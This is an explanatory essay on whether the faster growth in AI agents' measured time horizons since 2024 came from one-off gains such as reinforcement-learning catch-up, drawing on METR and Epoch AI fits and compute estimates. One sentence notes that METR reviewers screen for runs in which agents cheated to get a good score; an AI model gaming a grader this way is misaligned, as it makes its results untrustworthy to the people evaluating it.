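# Did the 2024–2025 Speed-Up in AI Agents' Time Horizons Come from One-Off Gains?

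## The speed-up in time horizons and what a one-off gain would look like

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. Its time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, so an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on work that takes a person an hour. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for its o3.

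They also noticed that o3 lay well above the long-run trend, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. METR's later measurements put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. Growth sped up around the time AI companies began training models to reason at length before answering, and training them heavily to use tools. The speed-up may therefore have been a one-off gain, since a company can go from hardly any training of a new kind to a great deal of it only once. If the fast growth came from such increases, it should fade as they end, and forecasts that extend the fast trend will predict milestones too early. If it came from a continuing source of gains, the fast trend is the better one to extend.

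### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and on most of the longer tasks they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times.

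The tasks vary widely in how long they take people. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time and uses an expert's estimate instead. Human times are scarcest for the longest tasks. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

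Then the agents attempt the same tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, staff first choose a suitable setup for each model using a small separate set of tasks. They then launch six runs per task (the original paper used about eight). Code scores each run, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated to get a good score. Each run is recorded as a success or a failure. The calculation does not include how long the agent took, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

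The last step turns successes and failures into a length. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and the fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate are four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the ratio is five, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and, since the curve is symmetric, 20% of the time on five-hour tasks.

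An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length can be much more reliable on some of them than on others. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can do them without knowing the project, and it bases its human times on how long newcomers take. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's own repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

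Any single horizon estimate is imprecise. METR's January estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The growth rate is more certain, because much of the error is common to all the models. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long and the slope hardly changes. In a note on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors at METR writes that whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds also makes little difference to a trend that spans several orders of magnitude. But he concedes that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of the long tasks, it could be misjudging how much growth accelerated in 2025.

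### Three doubling times

To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per day, so one divided by the slope is the doubling time in days. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the measurement (TH1.1), which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The yearly multiples in the last column are calculated from the doubling times.

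| Models included | Doubling time, original version | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

METR did not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the row for 2019 onwards combines their old values with new values for the other models.

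The 196.5-day doubling time in that row averages over both the slow and the fast years, so it understates how slow growth was before the speed-up. As a crude check, GPT-2 came out in February 2019 with a horizon of two seconds, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with one of about three and a half minutes. That is an increase by a factor of about 105, or 6.7 doublings in just over four years, which works out to about 220 days per doubling. Two endpoints make a poor trend line, but comparing 88.6 days with 196.5 days, if anything, understates the speed-up.

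The recent figures depend on the choice of tasks and statistical fit. A correction that METR (2026) made in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which would lengthen the 88.6 days by a few days. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability can take a model through that whole range. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published newer METR results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The updated plot includes more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

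### What changed in how companies build agents

Until 2024, companies improved their language models mainly by giving pre-training more computation, more data and better algorithms. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Some further training then turned this text predictor into a usable assistant.

In reinforcement learning (RL) on verifiable tasks, a model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Training then makes the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely. RL compute is the computation spent on this stage, as distinct from pre-training. The method has driven gains in coding and maths, as Newsroom America reports, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR's tasks are well suited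 to it because code scores them automatically. METR points out in its note that any task that can be graded automatically can also be used to train models with RL. So if RL is behind the speed-up, time horizons are among the first places one would expect to see its effect.

A reasoning model is trained with RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. OpenAI released the first widely available one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Generating the chain of thought makes these models use far more inference compute, the computation spent each time someone uses a model. Reasoning models therefore changed both the training and the amount of thinking per task at the same time.

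Tool use means that the model issues commands to other software. Early models were very bad at it. GPT-3 could not write a command in the required format even when the prompt spelled the format out. Kwa and colleagues describe one run in which GPT-4o wrote a script by sending each line as a separate command, while o1-preview edited files on the same task without trouble. Kwa and colleagues also sorted failed runs by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed caused 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 agent but only two of 32 by o1, though o1 was failing on harder tasks. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early.

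The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the tools, the prompts and the loop of actions. In METR's basic scaffold, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. A more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, has the model draft a plan, propose six commands and score them, then runs the command with the best score. METR used Triframe for o1, which seemed to struggle to act as an agent in the basic one.

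### A jump, a catch-up and a source that renews itself

Horizons grow by multiplication, so it helps to work with logarithms, where multiplying becomes adding. Write H for the horizon and count in doublings:

log₂ H = pre-training + RL + inference compute + tool-use training + scaffold + everything else

Each term is the number of doublings that one source has contributed so far, so the growth rate of the horizon is the sum of the growth rates of the terms. A doubling time of 196.5 days means 1.9 doublings a year, and one of 88.6 days means 4.1. An explanation of the speed-up must account for the extra 2.3 doublings a year through faster growth in one or more of these terms.

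The sum treats the sources as separate, although they depend on one another. RL probably does more for a model that pre-training has already made capable, and a scaffold's tools don't help a model that cannot use them. Splitting the credit between two such sources is therefore partly arbitrary. Still, the sum makes it possible to define "one-off" exactly, because a term can grow in three different ways.

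A one-off gain can make time horizons seem to be growing faster even when the underlying pace hasn't changed. Suppose somebody invents a scaffold that makes every model's horizon four times longer. The horizon jumps by two doublings, then keeps growing at the same rate as before, but a line drawn across the jump is too steep. At 196.5 days per doubling, the horizon gains 3.7 doublings in two years. With the scaffold it gains 5.7, and somebody who knew only the starting and finishing values would compute a doubling time of 128 days, which is close to METR's figure for the years since 2023.

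Catch-up growth lasts longer. It happens when an input starts as a small part of a budget and grows faster than the whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RL takes 1% of a company's training compute, that the whole budget grows fourfold a year, and that RL compute grows fortyfold. Then RL's share rises tenfold a year and reaches 100% after two years. From that point RL compute cannot grow faster than the budget. If every tenfold increase in RL compute doubles the horizon, RL contributes 1.6 doublings a year during the catch-up and 0.6 afterwards. The doubling a year that is lost came from RL's rising share. In practice the slowdown would come earlier and more gently, because no company would give all its training compute to RL.

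This is the story behind a prediction in *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January release. It puts growth at about tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024, and expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. (Tenfold a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 110 days, so the post is already more cautious than METR's 88.6.)

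A source that renews itself has no such ceiling, or at least none nearby. The usual candidate is AI that speeds up AI research, because better models help to produce still better ones. METR published a study of Anthropic's internal work in November 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises its findings. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. This is a good example of a self-renewing source, but it is a poor explanation of the speed-up in time horizons, which began in 2024. The study also covers only one company and measures benchmark scores rather than time horizons.

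A new technique such as RL can start with a one-off catch-up and also permanently improve how efficiently compute produces longer horizons. Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to act as agents might explain the growth since 2024, and that the gain might be a "one-time boost" from the easiest improvements. But they also thought growth might stay faster than the old trend, because such training could use compute more efficiently than pre-training as tasks get longer. On balance, they expected agent training to raise the growth rate compared with 2019–2024.

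### What remains when a one-off gain ends

When the source of a one-off gain runs out, its term in the sum stops contributing to growth but stays at the level it has reached. Companies still know how to run RL, and the next model starts from the level the last one reached. Calling a gain "one-off" does not imply that the progress was unreal or is about to reverse.

At the faster of METR's two doubling times, 88.6 days, the time horizon doubles 8.2 times in two years and grows about 300-fold. At the slower one, 196.5 days, it doubles 3.7 times and grows about 13-fold. From a starting horizon of four minutes, roughly GPT-4's, the faster rate leads to a horizon of 20 hours after two years and the slower rate to 53 minutes.

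If the fast source then runs out completely, both paths double every 196.5 days, and the first stays about 23 times ahead of the second permanently. That lead is 4.5 doublings, which would have taken about two years and five months at the slow rate, so the temporary speed-up brings every later milestone forward by that much. With the slower baseline of 220 days per doubling from the crude check above, the lead would be about 30 times.

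The end of the speed-up would still matter a great deal, because the date of a distant milestone depends much more on the doubling time than on the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated when models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, with a doubling time of 218 days, they put it 4.8 years away. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years, while making the doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is five doublings short of one month, which would take a little over 14 months at the fast rate and about 32 months at the slow one.

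### Why the difference does not show until late

Nobody observes the terms separately. METR measures their sum, which grows during a catch-up just as it would if the gains came from a source that renews itself. In the invented example, RL compute grows fortyfold in each of the first two years, so its contribution is a straight line on the logarithmic plot. A research process that AI had made permanently faster could produce a line with the same slope. The two lines would diverge when RL could no longer take a larger share of the compute budget, and fitting the curve before then, however carefully, can't show when that will happen. Estimating it requires data on how much compute goes into RL and how much a further tenfold increase adds.

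A bend in the line would not by itself show that a one-off gain had run out. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and a slowdown in pre-training would bend the line in the same way as the end of an RL catch-up. Conversely, if one catch-up ends just as another begins, the line stays straight, and a series of one-off gains looks like a single lasting source of growth. A forecaster could then correctly predict that the first gain would run out and still be wrong about the trend.

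A jump should be easier to recognise because it would in principle leave a step in existing data, but improvements rarely reach all models at once. OpenAI released its reasoning models as a series, o1-preview, then o1, then o3, each with more of the new training than the last, and a jump spread over several releases looks like a slope. There are also very few data points. When Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to 2024–2025 alone, they had seven frontier models, each with a horizon uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction.

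## Statistical fits to the trend: a jump, a faster slope, or noise

METR's plot could show a step in late 2024, a steeper line from early 2024 onwards, or a single straight line with a lucky run of releases at the end. One way to choose between these descriptions is to fit each to the earlier models and see which best predicts the later ones. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, does this for METR's time horizons and three other measures.

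### Eight curves and four measures of capability

Epoch used the logarithm of METR's time horizon and its own Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It also built one index from several maths benchmarks and another from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

Benchmark questions differ in difficulty, so Epoch built the maths and WeirdML indexes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ. Each question j gets a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

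chance that model i answers question j correctly = σ(aⱼ · (θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here σ is the same S-shaped logistic function that METR uses. A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty.

Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score (or the logarithm of the horizon) and t is the number of years since the first model in the data.

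| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | One constant rate throughout |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new slope, or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one break | A new slope from a date that the data pick |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
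| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration of adjustable strength |
| Exponential | y = a + b·exp(ct) | For horizons, a growth rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch judged the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For METR's series, it fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with the results for later models. It then added the next model to the fit and repeated the test until no later models remained. Its main score was the typical error on models released within six months of each cutoff, a limit it had chosen in advance.

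Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall on time horizons, the ECI and maths. The reasoning line starts higher, which is the jump, and is also two to three times as steep. This result held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that stops a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. But several of the accelerating curves did about as well on some measures, so Epoch does not commit to a precise growth rate.

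WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch offers two explanations. One is that companies have not focused their recent RL on settings like WeirdML's, where models have no external tools and get only five attempts to submit working code. The other is that only about a year of WeirdML data comes from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect even if it happened.

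None of the eight curves in Epoch's study can go from a slow slope to a fast one and back to a slow one. The study can therefore detect a speed-up, but it did not test whether the speed-up was temporary.

### How much of the speed-up is a jump

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 14 points a year on the reasoning line and by 6 on the other. This difference suggests that reasoning models brought a faster slope and not only a jump, which would have nearly settled the case for a one-off gain. Epoch's figures also make it possible to estimate the jump's share of the gain.

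In mid-September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. That 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' rate. By June 2026, the date of the last model in the fit, the reasoning line was about 18 points above the extended non-reasoning line. On these figures, the initial jump accounts for roughly a quarter of that gap and the steeper slope for the rest.

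The rise behind the six-point slope was uneven, however. In Epoch's table, the non-reasoning record barely moved in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next twelve months it climbed 11 points, to GPT-4.5. The reasoning models' 14 points a year is only about a quarter faster than that second year's gain. Much of the acceleration seems to have begun among models that Epoch does not class as reasoning models.

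Some of this may be noise, because Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130. If GPT-4's true score was near the bottom of that range, scores rose more during the flat year than they appear to have. Companies may also have improved their training, perhaps with some early RL, before they released any models that wrote out long chains of thought.

Epoch's labels are also crude. For simplicity, it counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. From March 2025 onwards, its reasoning trend is fitted to all the record-setting models, so it includes the effect of anything else that companies changed around that time.

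An earlier analysis also put the break before reasoning models. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet, and the best fit had them meeting on 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year. The 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The method could explain part of this mismatch. Two lines that have to meet can't show a jump, so if scores jumped in September, the fitted line would have to start climbing faster before then to reach the new level. The same method puts the break in METR's series in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 40%.

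The break in the trend is probably real. Epoch randomly resampled its 17 frontier data points 2,000 times, and a line with a bend fit better than a straight one in 90% of the samples by one standard criterion and in about 80% by a stricter one. This is decent evidence for so few points, but the speed-up could have been modest or dramatic, since its interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

### Four shapes, one past and several futures

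Epoch's contest was about whether growth had sped up. A February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compared different shapes of growth, including a curve that levels off, to see which METR's data support.

The post fits a single Bayesian model, which starts from prior assumptions and updates them on the data. It uses item response theory to estimate agents' abilities, task difficulties and the trend together, whereas METR estimates the horizons first and then the trend. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, but a random term lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The estimated spread is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

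The author then tried four shapes for the curve of ability over time. The table gives each shape's mean forecast, with 95% intervals, of when the 50% horizon will reach one month and 125 years.

| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (horizons grow exponentially) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
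| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic (growth keeps accelerating) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating (an S-curve with a ceiling) | Almost never | Almost never |

All four shapes fit METR's TH1.1 data about equally well. Their cross-validation scores differ by at most about six points and their predicted probabilities are almost equally accurate, so the choice between them depends largely on a forecaster's prior beliefs. The linear shape gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The author warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

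The power law could have shown growth either speeding up or slowing down, and the fit to the data showed it speeding up. The S-curve fits just as well. An S-curve accelerates or holds steady before it flattens, and METR's data up to December 2025 could all come from that early part. The data show no sign that growth had begun to slow, but they provide very little information about whether it would.

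Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the shapes would fit the early years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range best. A refit of all four shapes to the combined old and new data brought their scores even closer together, to within about three points, which doesn't support his guess. The refit also showed a visible kink in the trend around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, which is hard to fit with any single smooth curve. A line with a break around o1 looked better by eye, but that fit was not run because each one takes so long.

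*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) splits capability into a part from the base model and a part from reasoning, and assumes that growth from each runs out. It found that S-curves, which grow fastest at their inflection point and then slow, fit better than the alternatives it tried. It placed the base-model part's inflection point just after the release of o1-preview and projected that the reasoning part would soon reach its own, followed by a plateau.

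This is a mathematical version of the one-off explanation, since reasoning takes over just as the older source of progress fades. But the fit placed the second inflection at a date still in the future. Before an S-curve's inflection, its data look much like an exponential's, so the predicted plateau comes more from the choice of an S-curve than from the measurements. Even the first inflection is hard to check, because Epoch's records contain no non-reasoning models after GPT-4.5 that could show whether the older source was fading.

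### How the task suite and the start date change the result

The measured speed-up depends on which tasks are used. When METR moved from its old task suite to TH1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Growth since 2024 exceeded the long-run rate by 1.5 doublings per year on the old suite and by 2.3 on the new one, so changing the suite made the measured speed-up about 50% larger.

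The trend line is steeper on the new suite because the estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. According to METR, the two versions of GPT-4 came out 35% and 57% lower, while GPT-5 came out 55% higher and Claude Opus 4.5 11% higher. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and it thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also re-estimated fewer models, so the two lines are fitted to slightly different sets of models. For the period since 2023, where METR gives intervals for the doubling time on both suites, the intervals overlap considerably, at 129 to 211 days on the old suite and 107 to 161 days on the new one.

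Estimates from other sets of tasks differ. *BRIDGE* (2026) applies item response theory to several benchmarks at once, calibrates the difficulty scale to human completion times, and finds that time horizons double about every six months.

The start date matters because METR's horizons, like the ECI, were flat for a period after GPT-4. On TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November 2023 version has a horizon of 3.6 minutes. A line from the March version to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 151 days. A line from the November version gives 116 days because it leaves out the flat months. A trend that starts in 2024 excludes both versions and begins near the bottom of the steep part.

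It's hard to say which starting point is right. GPT-4 may have been ahead of the trend, in which case some of the fast growth afterwards was the field returning to its old trend. But that can explain only part of the speed-up, because even with the flat stretch included, the doubling time is 151 days, much shorter than the roughly 220 days between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The choice of starting point also makes a large difference to forecasts. Kwa and colleagues expected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2030 on the long-run trend, but possibly as early as the start of 2027 on the trend since 2024.

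### The small number of tasks behind the 2025 trend

During 2025, the leading horizon rose from about one hour to more than five. The original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, and critics have objected that forecasters and investors were drawing large conclusions from them. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours and on none at tasks of two to four hours. The longer group had only about six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, a subject in which the model's developer, Anthropic, may have chosen to hold it back. Replacing a few of those tasks could have changed the model's 59-minute horizon considerably.

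Critics also point out that METR has published descriptions of its tasks, so a company could improve its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR has tested a narrower concern, that models have seen the tasks themselves. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR excluded them in its March 2026 note on modelling choices, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%. Leaked tasks are therefore an unlikely cause of the trend, but the test doesn't address training on similar problems, which would raise scores on private tasks too.

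The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one task that Claude Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems. Even so, a few tasks added almost five hours to its horizon.

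The larger suite, TH1.1, reduced the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimate. But newer models then reached the top of TH1.1's range too. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) noted that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours and concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

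### Whether modelling choices could erase the speed-up

METR's March note covers the other choices in the calculation, most of which inflated the newest models' horizons. Until that month, METR's fit penalized steep success curves, which lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, exaggerating growth. Correcting this mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

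The logistic curve causes a similar problem. It predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the estimate dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better than the real ones. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

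Errors in the task lengths probably work in the same direction. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest listed task lengths are therefore likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might shorten the newest models' horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The correction made little difference for models before Opus 4.5.

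All of this makes the trend shallower, but not by much. At METR's rate since 2024, horizons double 8.2 times in two years. If the last model's true horizon is 35% shorter than METR's estimate, that falls by about 0.6 doublings, and the doubling time becomes roughly 96 days. If it is 60% shorter, the doubling time becomes about 105 days. METR's estimate would have to be 23 times the true value to bring the doubling time back to 196.5 days, and nothing in METR's note suggests an error close to that size. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions.

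### Cause and duration

The fits are good evidence that growth sped up in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models or somewhat earlier, but much weaker evidence about the cause. Epoch AI points out that companies scaled up inference compute, used RL more heavily and began to produce reasoning tokens within the same few months. A curve fitted to release dates can't separate the effects of these changes. WeirdML V2 is the closest thing to a comparison, since it takes away tools and limits attempts, and it doesn't show the speed-up. If that result held up with more data, it would suggest that the gains depend on what a model may do during a task, or on how closely the task resembles its training.

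Epoch found acceleration only on measures that rely heavily on programming and maths, where a program can check the answer. Whether other work also sped up is an open question. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That shows low ability on such tasks on one date, but ability might still have been rising quickly from an even lower level. Testing that would take a series of such scores going back to 2023.

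The duration of the speed-up is even harder to estimate from a fit. If the fast growth stopped and horizons went back to doubling every 196.5 days, the leading model's horizon six months later would be a little less than half of what the fast trend predicted. METR's error for a single model has usually been about a factor of two in either direction, so one new release would not be enough to detect the change. Detecting it would take several releases over most of a year, measured on a suite with enough long tasks to tell the models apart.

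## Compute accounting: how long reinforcement learning could grow from a small base

Compute budgets might show how long the fast growth in time horizons will last, which METR's curve cannot. If rising RL compute drove the speed-up, then the amount of RL compute used in 2024 and its growth rate give a rough date by which that growth had to slow down.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, RL compute could grow faster than the total compute budget only while it was a small share of that budget. Epoch AI applied the same argument to real models in May 2025 and thought RL could catch up within about a year. Leading companies publish very little about how they divide their compute, so most of the numbers in the argument are estimates.

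### How small the base was

Some of the clearest figures come from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes more about its training than its American rivals do. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training the V3 model took 2.664 million GPU hours (GPUs are the chips that run most AI training). The final stage, which included RL, took 5,000 GPU hours and cost about $10,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed.

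DeepSeek then built a reasoning model, R1, on top of V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1's RL stage cost about $1 million and generated about two trillion tokens. The table compares these two models with two other reasoning models whose developers published some details. Researchers usually count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Model | Compute after pre-training | Relative to pre-training |
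|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 GPU hours (all post-training) | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP (RL only) | About 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10²³ FLOP (RL only) | Under 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10²⁰ FLOP (RL only) | Under 0.01% |

Nvidia's model scored about as well as R1 and o1 on benchmarks. But before RL, both Nvidia's and Microsoft's models had learned from worked solutions that other reasoning models had written, so the two models are weak evidence of how much RL a company needs when it has no stronger model to copy.

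OpenAI has not published such figures for its own models. When it launched o3, it showed a chart of scores on AIME, a difficult maths competition, against training compute, in which the final o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. The presenters did not say which kind of compute this was. Epoch AI argues that it was almost certainly RL compute, because an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute already scored about 25%. A model with that little total training compute would probably have done very badly on AIME.

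Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same situation in a January 2025 essay. He wrote that RL spending was small at every company, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", at which a powerful new method was still early on its scaling curve. Companies were already working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

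R1's RL stage used a fifth as much compute as the pre-training of its base model, but DeepSeek's pre-training was relatively small. The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, over 160 times as much as R1's RL stage. A leading company could afford a run of that size, so the larger gap better indicates how much room it had to scale up RL.

### When the catch-up should end

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold a year. Epoch AI put the growth of total training compute at about fourfold a year, so RL gains on the total by a factor of 250 a year. Starting from a gap of G, it catches up after

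years = log G / log 250

By this calculation, RL would take ten months to close a 100-fold gap and 15 months to close a 1,000-fold gap. Counting from o1's full release in December 2024, it would have caught up in October 2025 or March 2026.

The date depends little on the size of the starting gap, since a gap ten times larger adds only five months. It depends more on the growth rate, which comes from a single pair of models. Epoch allows for a tenfold increase taking three to five months. At those rates, RL would need 7 to 13 months to close a 100-fold gap and 11 to 20 months to close a 1,000-fold gap.

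After the catch-up, RL compute grows fourfold a year instead of a thousandfold, or 0.6 tenfold steps a year instead of three. If RL compute caused the whole speed-up in time horizons and every step adds the same amount, three steps a year produced the extra 2.3 doublings a year, about 0.75 doublings per step. After the catch-up, RL would still add about 0.45 doublings a year to the 1.9 from everything else, and horizons would double about every 158 days. So even if RL compute explains the whole speed-up, the end of the catch-up would not slow growth all the way to the old doubling time of 196.5 days.

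### What a tenfold increase costs

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), explains why the price of scaling RL changes so sharply. If RL compute is r times pre-training compute, making it ten times larger multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the results for RL at 1% of pre-training and at parity (equal to pre-training). The other rows below use the same formula. The last column shows how long a budget that grows fourfold a year would take to cover the increase if pre-training stays the same size.

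| RL relative to pre-training | A tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by | Time for the budget to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5 months |
| 100% (parity) | 5.5 | 15 months |
| 1,000% | 9.2 | 19 months |

A company that holds pre-training constant can therefore raise RL compute tenfold every four or five months until RL compute matches pre-training compute. The next tenfold increase after that takes more than a year. Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold, while total training costs had at most doubled. He thought companies might manage another factor of 10 or 100 before cheap scaling ended.

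OpenAI seems to have held pre-training down while it scaled RL. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until then had used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for everything after it. With the new reasoning techniques, a company could get the same performance using roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training matches one with $200 million, and each has $2 million of post-training.

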